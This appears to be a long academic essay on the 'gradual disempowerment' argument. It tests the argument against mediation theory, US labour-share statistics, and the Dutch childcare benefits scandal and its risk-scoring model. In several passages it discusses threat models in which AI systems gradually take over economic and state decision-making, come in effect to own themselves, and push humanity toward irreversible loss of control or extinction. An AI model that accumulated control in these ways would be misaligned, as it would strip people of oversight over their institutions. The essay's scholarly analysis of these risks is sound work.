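Peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers before publication, is a small example of AI taking part in selection. A detection tool, which can make mistakes, classified 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, as AI-generated, although the conference prohibited such reviews. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of papers that had received one from a person and one from an AI. The AI-generated reviews gave scores one point higher on average. They paid less attention to clarity and significance, and more to whether others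 could reproduce the work and apply it on a larger scale. A reviewer who submits an AI-generated review still has a relation to the paper, but as the person who uploaded an opinion about it rather than as a colleague who read it, which is what the conference wanted.

Human organisers still oversee the reviewing, so the reviewers are not yet dispensable. Replacement here is partial, as it was with the scribes. Kulveit and his co-authors forecast what happens if replacement reaches every role at once. The researchers who studied language chose podcasters and essay writers because these people still take part in culture, so none of that evidence can test the forecast.

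### Nobody in the relation

Suppose one AI system writes a story, a second revises it, and a third recommends it to a fourth, which learns from it. No person reads it. Mediation theory has no obvious way to describe this, because each of Ihde's formulas contains an "I" that stands for a person. Wellner reversed the arrow in these formulas for AI, but it still ends at a person.

Newer extensions of mediation theory still include a person. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (Rost, 2026) describes a three-part relation between a human, a language model and a computer that the model rebuilds as the human works. For example, when someone sketches a garden on a tablet, the model adds a slider for the seasons and a question about whether the pond needs a filter. The model does things the user didn't request, but in response to something the user is trying to do.

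A mediation theorist could treat the exchange between the four AI systems as a background relation, like central heating, but only if it eventually affected what people read. Even then, the theorist would describe the effect on readers but not how the AI systems selected the stories.

Marco Pavanini, a philosopher at the University of Turin, thinks the theory has a deeper problem. In *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* (2024), he argues that the theory's leading figures say humans and technologies form each other, but tacitly assume something "exclusively human" that technology reaches only later. One of his examples is Verbeek's idea of "cyborg relations", in which devices such as brain implants merge with the body. Verbeek wrote that with them "technology has started to interfere explicitly with the nature of human beings". Pavanini objects that "started" implies human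 nature had previously been left alone, and he asks what makes an antidepressant so different from a traditional medicinal infusion.

Pavanini's other main example is Ihde's thought experiment about people who live without technology in a protected garden and eat fish and nuts. Pavanini asks how they caught the fish and cracked the nuts. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, roughly half a million years older than the first known members of the genus *Homo*, so on this evidence humans have always had technology.

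The criticism of Ihde seems right, at least as a point about evolution. The criticism of Verbeek is less clearly right, because in the same passage he wrote that intentionality, the mind's directedness towards things, "used to be" a concept reserved for humans. He may have been reporting what philosophers believed rather than his own view, though his remark about human nature is harder to read this way.

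Mediation theory can't describe the four AI systems because it needs a person from whose point of view to describe the relation. Verbeek and Rosenberger keep the distinction between humans and technologies for this purpose. Even if Pavanini is right that the theory hides a belief in pure human nature, Verbeek could give up that belief without loss, and his strong version of co-constitution implies that he should. He would still need the person's point of view. For Ihde, an object becomes a technology through its uses, which Pavanini takes to mean use by humans. By that definition, AI systems that exchanged stories nobody read, for nobody's purposes, would not be technologies. This position is consistent, but it leaves the theorist with nothing to study where Kulveit and his co-authors are most worried.

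Pavanini's suggested remedy is to borrow an idea from the philosophers Bernard Stiegler and Peter Sloterdijk, that technology also transmits memory and acts as an agent of selection. Books, for instance, preserve what their writers knew, and in a society that depends on reading, mild short-sightedness becomes a handicap for anyone without glasses. These terms are much closer to the evolutionary vocabulary of Kulveit and colleagues. A mediation theorist could use them to follow a story from one AI system to the next and ask what each system kept.

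Pavanini is less alarmed. He thinks people feel diminished by AI because they imagine themselves as originally separate from technology and superior to it. He wants people to judge each invention in its context, not to welcome them all. He may well be right that wounded pride explains this feeling, but the fear of disempowerment doesn't depend on pride, since a person could accept that tools made us human and still worry about who or what will choose the tools.

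One of his own distinctions supports that worry. He writes that human beings, like domesticated animals, can no longer survive outside an artificial environment, but unlike those animals, they create and maintain it themselves. If AI systems took over that work, the difference would disappear. Kulveit and his co-authors also compare people in an AI-run economy to cattle on an industrial farm. Cattle and farms have shaped each other for a long time, since farmers breed cows to suit the milking machines and build the stalls to fit the cows, but the cows have no say in what the farm is for.

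## Work and income when AI replaces human labour

The worst outcomes in the cultural argument require AI to control something people need, and people get most of what they need through the economy. Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to explain why the economy usually meets those needs. Farmers, agricultural scientists, drivers and baristas supply a woman with coffee because she will pay for it, though few of them will ever meet her. She can pay because she also does work that somebody wants. If she and enough others switch to tea, producers will shift land and ships to tea without anyone voting on it.

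Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and Kulveit and his co-authors put labour's share of GDP at about 60%, so people account for most of the demand and most of the supply. Markets meet demand whether or not it is moral, and human trafficking survives today because it has customers. An economy is implicitly aligned with people, in that it serves them, as long as they have money to spend, and most of them get it by working.

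People also steer the economy on purpose when they strike, boycott companies, refuse to work for tobacco firms or give to charity. All of this depends on having labour or money that others want. A tobacco firm that once struggled to recruit good chemists could use AI instead, and households with less income have less to withhold in a boycott.

Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that a few rich people will gain power over everyone else, which is often the focus of debates about automation. They also think power could pass to AI systems, which may increasingly choose a firm's staff, suppliers and investments and recommend what households buy. A shopper who lets an AI assistant pick her coffee still pays for it, but her taste affects the choice only as far as the assistant follows it.

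### Why firms would hand over decisions

Suppose a freight company has a planner approve every change of route. A rival lets its AI redirect lorries through the night as fuel prices and traffic change, and can charge less. However good the planner is, the first company loses money while its lorries wait for her approval. Kulveit and colleagues expect this competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI to spread from routine tasks to investment and supply chains, where AI may eventually decide better and faster than people. By then there could be too many decisions, made too quickly, for anyone to check.

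Competition also discourages careless delegation, since a firm will lose customers if its AI sends forty lorries to the wrong port. The pressure to drop human approval becomes strong only once the AI's mistakes cost the firm less than checking does. That can happen either because the AI is good or because someone else pays for its mistakes.

AI is also easier to scale than human labour. A company with a good AI dispatcher can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing, whereas it must train each human dispatcher separately. The law also favours AI, because employers must pay human workers minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while AI systems face few comparable rules or costs. Legislators could change this legal advantage fairly easily if they wanted to.

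Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", which can begin before AI can do the job. If an accounting firm expects to automate its junior work in five years, it has little reason to train juniors now, and students have little reason to study for those jobs. The money goes into AI instead, and the later shortage of trained accountants makes AI look necessary. The shortage should also raise accountants' pay and draw students back, though Kulveit and colleagues don't discuss this effect. But training takes years, and few students will start it if they expect the higher pay to disappear before they qualify.

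### Sixty out of a hundred

An invented example shows the difference between relative and absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. AI then cuts workers' share of output to 10%, while total output grows either a lot or a little.

| | Output | Labour's share | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| Fast growth | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
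| Slow growth | 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 |

With fast growth, workers are two-thirds richer than before, so their loss is only relative. With slow growth, their income halves even though the economy triples. Workers' income is output multiplied by labour's share. When that share falls to a sixth of what it was, output has to grow sixfold, from 100 to 600, for workers to earn as much as before.

The relative loss still matters when the two groups want to buy the same things. In an auction for building land, workers could once outspend owners by three to two, but now owners can outspend them by nine to one. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI companies could bid up land, energy and raw materials in this way. Suppose workers used to spend 30 of their 60 on housing, food and heating. If those things became four times as expensive, workers would need 120, and even with fast growth they have only 100.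 Workers can therefore become poorer in absolute terms while total output is still rising.

Redistribution could restore workers' old income much more easily than their old share of all income. In the slow-growth case, a tax of about 11% on the owners' 270 would raise 30, enough to restore workers' old income. In the fast-growth case, the government would have to transfer 500 of the owners' 900 to bring workers back to 60% of all income. Income from shares or property would also help workers who owned them. So a society could afford to keep everyone comfortable and still leave most people with little influence over what it produces.

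Wages may also rise before they fall. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over more and more tasks until none are left for people. Wages grow at first, then collapse shortly before full automation. For example, a builder whose AI handles the drawings, permits and orders can finish more houses in a year, so his remaining work becomes more valuable. Once machines can lay the bricks too, he can't charge more than the machines cost. The model assumes full automation, so it isn't evidence that full automation will happen. But if the model is roughly right, good wages today are little reassurance. The argument is also hard to test early, because it is consistent with both rising and falling wages. Labour's share of income is a somewhat better early sign.

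### A record low that began before AI

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls labour's share "remarkably stable" at around 60% for over a century. Recent American figures make that look out of date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That figure covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed. A measure for the whole economy, which counts only employees' pay and benefits, was 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

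Most of this decline happened before companies had much AI to use. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows a fall from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the start of 2026. The share was already mostly between 54% and 57% from 2010 onwards. The economist Gregory Daco, interviewed in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), attributes the productivity gains behind the latest figures to a decade of ordinary automation, cautious hiring and capital spending. He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated gains in fewer companies.

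The details of the government's release support him. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hours worked in American business rose by 0.4%. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, hours would probably be falling. Workers' share shrank because the price of output rose by 4.7%, while labour costs per unit of output rose by only 1.4%. Output per hour outside farming grew by 2.2%, almost exactly its average since 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) lists early effects of AI as one possible reason why output has been growing faster than hours, alongside other efficiency gains and better use of existing staff.

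Real hourly pay fell by 0.1% over the same year. American workers were falling behind owners, while their own pay barely changed in absolute terms. Daco blames much of the weakness in pay on oil prices, which had pushed up inflation.

The evidence on jobs is mixed. In Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, says there has been "relatively little displacement" so far, but sees signs that AI is replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger, less experienced ones. According to 方's *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the American economy, employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026. They attributed 121,401 of these, about a fifth, to AI, more than twice the AI-related total for all of 2025. But only 1,265 of the AI-related cuts came in October, the lowest monthly figure of the year.

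These are employers' own explanations, and a company may prefer to blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway because of weak sales. Announced cuts also don't count the people other firms hire. International Business Times reported that by early December, weekly claims for unemployment benefit had fallen to their lowest level in decades. But hiring has also been weak, and a firm that keeps its staff but stops hiring graduates won't appear in the layoff figures.

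About 17% to 20% of American firms used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to 方. The share is much higher among large firms. Yardeni Research's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026), a table of central bankers' speeches, cites Barr's figure that it rose from 33% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. These figures are a poor guide to how much firms delegate to AI, which is what the disempowerment argument is about, because a company may count as a user whether one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot or AI runs its entire purchasing department.

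The larger losses are still forecasts. In a February 2026 speech, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?*, Barr described three possible futures, one of which includes a giant population of "unemployable" workers, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*. By November he was urging preparation for serious disruption without predicting it. He thought much would depend on whether competition made AI cheap and widely available or a few companies kept most of the gains. Daco sees no reason why labour's share should stop falling at 50%, but he recalls that in the 1990s a handful of technology firms gained first and wages rose later, as cheap software spread.

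### Other work and other customers

So far, when machines have taken over work such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, workers have moved into jobs that machines couldn't do, despite repeated predictions that workers would become unnecessary. Barr sees some of this happening again. IANS's *US* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI is raising demand in some sectors and "even creating new occupations". His colleague Christopher Waller calls capital and labour complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful.

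Following the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines automated narrow tasks, whereas AI may also be able to do the new jobs. A company that invents the job of "AI auditor" could give it to an AI. This reply is strong if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work, but not if there is a lot of that work it can't do.

A more technical objection is that people would still have a comparative advantage in something. Even a lawyer who types faster than her secretary gains by leaving the typing to him, because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, leaving some work to people could be worthwhile even if AI were better at everything. But comparative advantage guarantees only that people have something useful to do, not that it pays enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but the work no longer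 paid for their feed.

Some customers will also prefer a person, however capable machines become. They may keep paying to hear a live pianist or to have a priest at a funeral. Such jobs could support many people in a rich economy, but these workers can't all live on what they pay one another. Some of their customers need income from another source, and if labour income has mostly disappeared, those customers must be owners of capital or people who receive public payments.

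A coffee chain has little reason to hold back from automating, even though it can't sell to people with no income. It saves its whole wage bill and loses only the few cups its own staff would have bought. Businesses can also sell to one another. Roytburg reports that American net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year through 2023.

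Those servers still work largely for human users. Kulveit and colleagues imagine a much later stage, in which almost all economic activity goes into computing infrastructure and calculations for purposes that mean nothing to people. It is hard to see who would pay for that as long as people own the companies. Either the owners would have to lose control of their money, or the AI systems would have to acquire their own. The paper raises the second possibility, suggesting that some AI systems may in effect come to own themselves. The argument for complete disempowerment therefore requires both falling wages and a reason to think that human owners would lose control.

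### Owning the machines

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people can't count on owning capital to keep them in charge. He grants that humanity could become a rentier class, contributing little or nothing to the AI economy but living well off its output because it owns the capital. He also grants that this may be close to the best outcome from a purely human point of view.

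Ownership depends on others honouring it. A shareholder relies on managers to tell her the truth about the company, on courts to rule in her favour when they don't, and on officials to enforce the ruling. If AI systems do all this work, she depends on them to protect her ownership, even though they need nothing from her. Similarly, the early medieval kings of the Franks kept their crown for generations while their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, ran the kingdom, until one of those officials took the crown in 751.

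The comparison shows that someone can keep a title and lose control, but the mayor wanted to be king, and gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen without any AI wanting power. A closer parallel might be an heir who inherits a chemical company and knows no chemistry. Each year her managers, who may be perfectly loyal, bring her three plans and recommend one. She approves it because she cannot judge the others. She remains rich, and the company still acts in her name, but her wishes have less and less influence on what it makes. Whether she has lost power depends on whether she could still change the company's course if she strongly disliked it. A loyal AI manager might make that easier by explaining the chemistry. The case against relying on ownership is therefore strongest if AI systems are only roughly loyal, or if owners who take the time to understand each decision lose out to owners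 who don't.

Even if owners stay in control, most people own little. The richest tenth of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth and the poorer half hold 2%, according to 方. If capital income followed the same pattern, the poorer half would receive 18 of the owners' 900 in the fast-growth example. A small group of people would still direct the economy, but most people would have lost control of it. Kulveit and colleagues worry both about this outcome and about humanity as a whole losing control, and evidence for one shouldn't count as evidence for the other. So far, the American figures bear mainly on the concentration of income among people.

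Governments could spread the gains through taxes, a basic income or public ownership of shares. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such measures might keep people prosperous. But people who live on a public payment can't strike for a bigger one, and the payment lasts only as long as the government wants to make it or voters can force it to. Economics alone can't settle the political question of whether a state that no longer depended on its citizens' taxes would still listen to them.

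### Two translators

A woman who translates washing machine manuals from German used to work out each English sentence herself. She now starts from an AI system's fluent English draft and looks for mistakes. She checks numbers and warnings closely, but she no longer thinks of phrases that the draft didn't suggest. Her clients ask her to "look over" a translation instead of writing one, and they pay her less per word than before.

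A mediation theorist could describe well how the software has changed what a text is to the translator, what she counts as skill and how her clients see her work. The last of these changes directly affects her income. Catching a mistranslated safety warning may take as much knowledge as translating the sentence from scratch, but it looks like proofreading to a client who receives a clean draft. An economist who only lists the tasks AI can perform could miss this loss of standing.

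Suppose that another woman uses the same software to translate documents for courts, which by law accept them only with a sworn translator's signature. She works with the same kind of draft, pays it the same attention and feels the same doubts about her craft, so her relation with the software is nearly identical to that of the woman who translates manuals. But she has more bargaining power. When a client offers her less, she refuses, and the client has to come back. When the translator of manuals refuses, her client publishes the draft as it is.

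A mediation theorist could widen the description to include the clients, who also have relations with the software. That would help, because the manual company now sees the draft as a finished product, while the court's client sees it as unusable. But to explain who wins the argument over pay, the theorist would still have to ask what each client can do without the translator. Nothing in the human–technology–world scheme prompts that question, so critics who accuse the theory of neglecting power can fairly cite this case.

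Mediation theory can describe how technology affects a worker without addressing whether anyone still needs her work. After a translator of manuals loses her clients, for example, a theorist could fully describe how a job website's rankings make her see herself as a poor match without mentioning the company that no longer needs her.

In the disempowerment argument, work matters only because it gives people something to withhold. A mediation theorist might object that people have not always been workers, since factories, with their machines and clocks, helped to create people who sell their time by the hour. But the argument does not depend on hourly work. A medieval peasant may never have sold an hour of his time, but his lord depended on the grain he grew, so he too had something to withhold.

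Mediation theory can help explain why people decide not to learn a skill. Kulveit and colleagues treat this decision as a response to incentives, with students investing less in a profession when they expect it to pay less. But students first have to form that expectation, and Kudina's loop of interpretation includes what people expect of a technology before they use it. A seventeen-year-old may give up German because a chatbot did her homework in ten seconds. Her friend, who had to correct what the chatbot wrote about her grandmother's village, may keep studying the language. Both face the same job market, so wage statistics would not explain why only one of them becomes a translator.

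## The state: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Over roughly fifteen years, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded money that many no longer had. Humans staffed the tax office, the ministries and the courts throughout, so the case is a useful test of the claim that a state that needs people will serve them fairly well.

### Everything back for one mistake

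The Netherlands introduced the benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study. It covers up to 96% of childcare costs for families on low incomes and a third for those with high incomes. The tax office pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so there are always some families who have to return money.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a small mistake could leave a parent owing a whole year's benefits. Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000 and the state paid €11,000 of it. If the mother paid only half of her own €1,000, or forgot to sign the contract with the nursery, the office could demand the whole €11,000 back. If an official had also labelled her a fraudster, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, because she had received more than €10,000 in a year. She then lost the right to repay in instalments. Poorer families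 tended to owe more, since they had received more.

Officials called this the "all-or-nothing" approach. The first parliamentary inquiry's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", Tweede Kamer, 2020), found that the law did not strictly require it but gave officials little room to make exceptions. In 2004, the Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended a hardship clause for distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the office had so many payments to make that it would have to work like a machine, and that exceptions would be sand in the gears. Parliament passed the law without the clause.

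The pressure to catch fraudsters grew after 2011, especially when a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. From 2013, a special team pursued childcare businesses that it suspected of organised fraud. The office treated these businesses' customers as a group, and accepted that this would harm honest families too. According to Amnesty International, the office also had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their costs. That gave it a reason to collect money whether or not the accusations were true.

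Families went into debt, and some lost their jobs or homes. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. That figure doesn't show how many removals resulted from the debts. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authorities had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights".

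### What the risk score did

In 2013, the tax office began to use a "risk classification model", a program that estimated how likely an application was to contain a mistake. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) describes the model in detail in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, its report on how the office used applicants' nationality. The model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. The office approved low-scoring applications automatically, while officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. These checks usually involved a request for documents and could delay a family's payments.

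One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, though it could not produce a high score by itself. The authority found that the office had used this indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign parents had a right to the benefit if they lived in the country lawfully, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The office dropped the nationality indicator after retraining showed that it no longer helped predict mistakes.

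The model played a smaller part in the affair than its frequent description as an algorithm scandal suggests. It did not choose the group fraud cases, although investigators sometimes looked up its scores to add to a suspicion they already had. Amnesty International calls the model a small but important part of the story, and it is unclear how many of the victims it picked out. The all-or-nothing approach and some of the worst discrimination required no machine learning. After an alert concerning 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Civil servants also referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

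### Reading a parent through a number

Mediation theory can still explain something about the officials who handled the flagged files. An official who reads a risk score has a hermeneutic relation with it, as one does with a thermometer, but someone reading a thermometer knows what it measures. The official could not see which indicators had raised the score, only that the system had selected the file for checking. She might normally have assumed that an applicant who missed a signature was in a hurry, but in a flagged file the omission could look like the problem she was supposed to find. The model estimated the chance of a mistake, yet she had the power to call the applicant a fraudster, which is a claim about intent.

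The parent saw the state differently too. She received a letter asking for more proof of her entitlement, and when she asked what was missing, the office often did not answer. Unlike Longo and Kudina's ChatGPT users, who could dispute a description of themselves because they could read it, she could not read the description of her. Her position was closer to that of the traveller at Wellner's border gate.

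The Ghanaian case shows a similar effect with a much simpler tool. A searchable database let officials treat six thousand people, most of whom had presumably never met, as a single suspect group. A clerk with paper files might have been just as prejudiced, but would have needed far longer to act on that prejudice.

The nationality indicator had lost its predictive value by 2018, which is not what we would expect if the officials and the model had kept making each other worse. In that kind of feedback loop, officials would look harder for faults in flagged files and find more of them, and those files could then teach the model to flag similar people. This would be a clear example of co-constitution, at least in the weak sense.

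The later effort to compensate parents is better evidence for the mediation reading. The government first gave each applicant a quick check and then a fuller assessment, in which a caseworker had more time and information and asked for the parent's own story. By the end of 2025, the fuller assessment had identified about 14,740 victims whom the quick check had missed, roughly a third of all those recognised. The extra information may explain much of the difference, but a parent whose claim looked unfounded in the quick check could still be recognised as a victim of the state in the fuller assessment.

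### How the wrong came to light

As early as August 2013, some officials in the social affairs ministry circulated a warning that full repayment was a heavy punishment for parents who had known nothing of any fraud. The warning changed little. Responsibility was spread over several ministries, and the courts kept approving the practice.

Childcare businesses were well placed to notice a pattern because they dealt with many parents, each of whom might think her own case was an unlucky error. Nextens, a Dutch tax information service, reports that a childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016 that the tax office kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities. A nursery in Almere complained after half of its parents lost the benefit, nearly all of them from immigrant families. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of a few hundred families in August 2017, but senior officials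 regarded this as an isolated case they had already dealt with. Journalists at RTL Nieuws and the newspaper *Trouw* kept investigating.

In July 2017, the tax office told the data protection authority that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not select people for checks by nationality. The director of its benefits division did not concede until April 2019 that this was partly wrong and partly incomplete. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that the authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

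The Council of State upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The Tweede Kamer inquiry blamed administrative judges for helping to keep the practice going and neglecting their duty to protect individuals. The head of the data protection authority accused the court of discrimination, according to Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021).

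Members of parliament had also approved the harsh law, and ministers had repeatedly given them late, incomplete or incorrect information. In November 2020, members of parliament questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. They published their report in December, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

Compensation has taken much longer. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report, 69,577 parents had applied by 31 December 2025. The government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims and had paid 43,301 at least €30,000 each. It had received 19,903 objections to its decisions, of which about 8,700 were still open. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, the responsible minister acknowledged that some parents had waited a long time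 for a final settlement because they had suffered additional damage. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house, that it aimed to complete financial redress for all parents by the end of 2027.

### Taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues think states serve people largely because they cannot function without them. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to defend it. To get a skilled workforce and a willing army, many states built schools and extended the right to vote. Everyday government relies mostly on people paying their taxes and obeying the law without being forced. Dictators also need people to staff the secret police, and a ruler who mistreats his soldiers' families risks a coup.

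Officials offer another kind of protection, because they can use judgment when they apply a rigid law, and a police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to find AI attractive partly because AI systems, if the government can control them, don't take bribes, build up a rival power base or disobey on grounds of conscience. They would also be faster and cheaper than officials, and a state that refused to use them could fall behind its rivals. Citizens might enjoy lower crime and better services for a while, even as politicians increasingly asked AI systems what laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

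Oil-rich countries are the closest existing comparison. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Such a government depends less on its citizens' taxes, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. The government can also use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that taxes on AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue.

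The comparison understates their worry in one respect, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police officers and clerks, and AI might replace many of these too. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one since, so institutions that developed while a state needed its people may survive when that need declines. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still taxes its citizens heavily and depends on them for nearly everything except drilling revenue, so its history doesn't show what happens when the need disappears.

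### Human officials were not enough

The Dutch state had human officials at every stage, and they did severe harm. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that human involvement keeps states somewhat tied to human needs, so the scandal doesn't refute them, but it shows how loose that tie can be. The benefit existed to help parents work, so the victims were people whose labour and taxes the state wanted. But a state that needs its population as a whole can ruin tens of thousands of families with little effect on its revenue.

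The case also shows that a state can lose the benefit of official discretion while it still employs the officials. The cabinet wanted an office that worked like a machine, and it got one by writing rules that left little room for mercy. Where officials used their own judgment, they sometimes made matters worse, as when they pursued everyone from Ghana. A well-designed AI system with a hardship clause might have treated parents better than the officials did. Since human officials aren't reliably kind, the argument for keeping them has to be that some will object when a policy goes badly wrong, and that someone will eventually listen.

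The parents had almost nothing to withhold from the tax office. They could not strike against it, and many were too poor to hire lawyers for years of litigation. Help came mainly through investigations, parliamentary questions and court rulings, which are examples of what Kulveit and colleagues call explicit alignment. This is evidence that deliberate control can work for people with little bargaining power, which proponents of the disempowerment argument tend to doubt. But the journalists, judges and politicians who helped the parents belonged to a state that still depended on its people in many other ways, and the case can't show what they would have achieved in a state that did not.

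### What would survive if AI did the work

Reporters could still publish, but they would have fewer insiders to talk to, because an AI system might never feel uneasy about a spreadsheet of nationalities and contact someone outside. But it could leave better records than people do. When the data protection authority asked for the results of searches by nationality, it learned that an employee had deleted them, supposedly to comply with privacy law. The model's scorecards were easier to examine because the office had kept eight from 2016 to 2019, each listing every indicator. Complete logs of an AI system's decisions could greatly help an investigator if the government had to hand them over and somebody could understand them.

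The second condition may be harder to meet. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that a right to contest decisions is of little use once institutions have lost the expertise to exercise it. The paper is speculative and relies on simulations, but the Dutch investigation did need that expertise. Inspectors visited the tax office twice, examined its systems and interviewed staff before they could establish what the model did.

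Parliament could still summon ministers and dismiss a cabinet, but it would be harder to find out who knew what. Nobody can usefully put an AI system under oath, and a minister could truthfully say that no official had warned her. Elections might continue unchanged, but they did little to correct this scandal. Two months after the cabinet resigned, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again, and he returned to office.

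Courts might be the most vulnerable if judges came to rely on AI for their reasoning. In 2019, the Council of State rejected the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had defended for years. An AI system trained on its earlier rulings would have had plenty of evidence that this reading was correct. It might still have found the opposing argument, perhaps sooner than the judges did. But if the tax office and the court used similar systems, an appeal might not be an independent check on the tax office's decision.

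Some governments have begun to use AI in lawmaking. In April 2025, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that is meant to use AI to help draft and revise legislation. The planned system would connect the country's laws with court rulings and data on public services, track the effects of each law, and propose amendments. The government said this could make lawmaking up to 70% faster. People still approve the laws, and it isn't clear from the announcement how much they will rely on the AI's drafts. But the country has large oil revenues and no personal income tax, so its government already depends less on its citizens' money than most governments do.

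A system of this kind could also do some good. If the Dutch government had used one to track the effects of its benefit law, it might have seen years earlier that repayment demands were driving families into debt. But it would have had to ask for that information, and for most of this period it was focused on finding more fraud.

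## How gradual change is supposed to end in catastrophe

A loss of influence in one part of society isn't yet a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain why other parts of society would fail to correct it. Dutch parents eventually got some redress because journalists, judges and members of parliament could correct the tax office. Similar corrections might be possible if AI weakened people's position more widely. The state could tax the owners of the machines when workers lost income, and the press could complain if the government ignored people's interests.

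### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues think the connections between institutions can spread harm as easily as they limit it. Governments can restrain tobacco companies, for example, but for decades tobacco companies also used their profits to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking. An AI company that had replaced much of a country's workforce could afford far more lobbying.

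A remedy in one part of society can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, for example, it gains leverage over households whose taxes it used to depend on. A government that protects people from manipulative AI-generated media needs the power to decide what may circulate, and it could use that power against its critics. Giving voters more direct control over the government would not help much if AI systems had already shaped what the voters wanted.

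Kulveit and colleagues also see similar incentives throughout society. AI companies oppose some regulation to protect their profits, states compete over AI for economic and military advantage, and some people who love a chatbot try to reduce the stigma of such relationships. These groups don't coordinate, but they all make it easier for AI to take over human roles.

The argument depends most on these shared incentives. If the connections between institutions are neutral, they can also spread good influence, as they did in the Dutch scandal. Things get steadily worse only if most of the pressure is in the same direction.

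The losses become permanent when people want to reverse them but no longer can. People without a vote could still threaten to revolt, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated surveillance and policing would let a government predict unrest and stop it early. Extinction could follow if the economy no longer depended on people or was controlled by them, because it might then use the land, energy and food they need for other things. The paper presents extinction as plausible but not certain. It quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose personal estimate is a 50% chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AI, probably from pollution, exhausted resources or war. It is hard to see how anyone could check this estimate.

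### A blackout on three continents

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different route, which she calls an accumulative catastrophe. Smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor together cause the damage. Most writers on the subject have instead imagined what she calls a decisive catastrophe, a single abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine.

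She borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one part and spreads to those connected to it, as when one failed power station overloads the next. The effects then reinforce each other, and past a threshold the whole system changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under growing pressure.

Her main example is set in 2040, when AI assistants help run homes and cities and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for the harms that have built up by then: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

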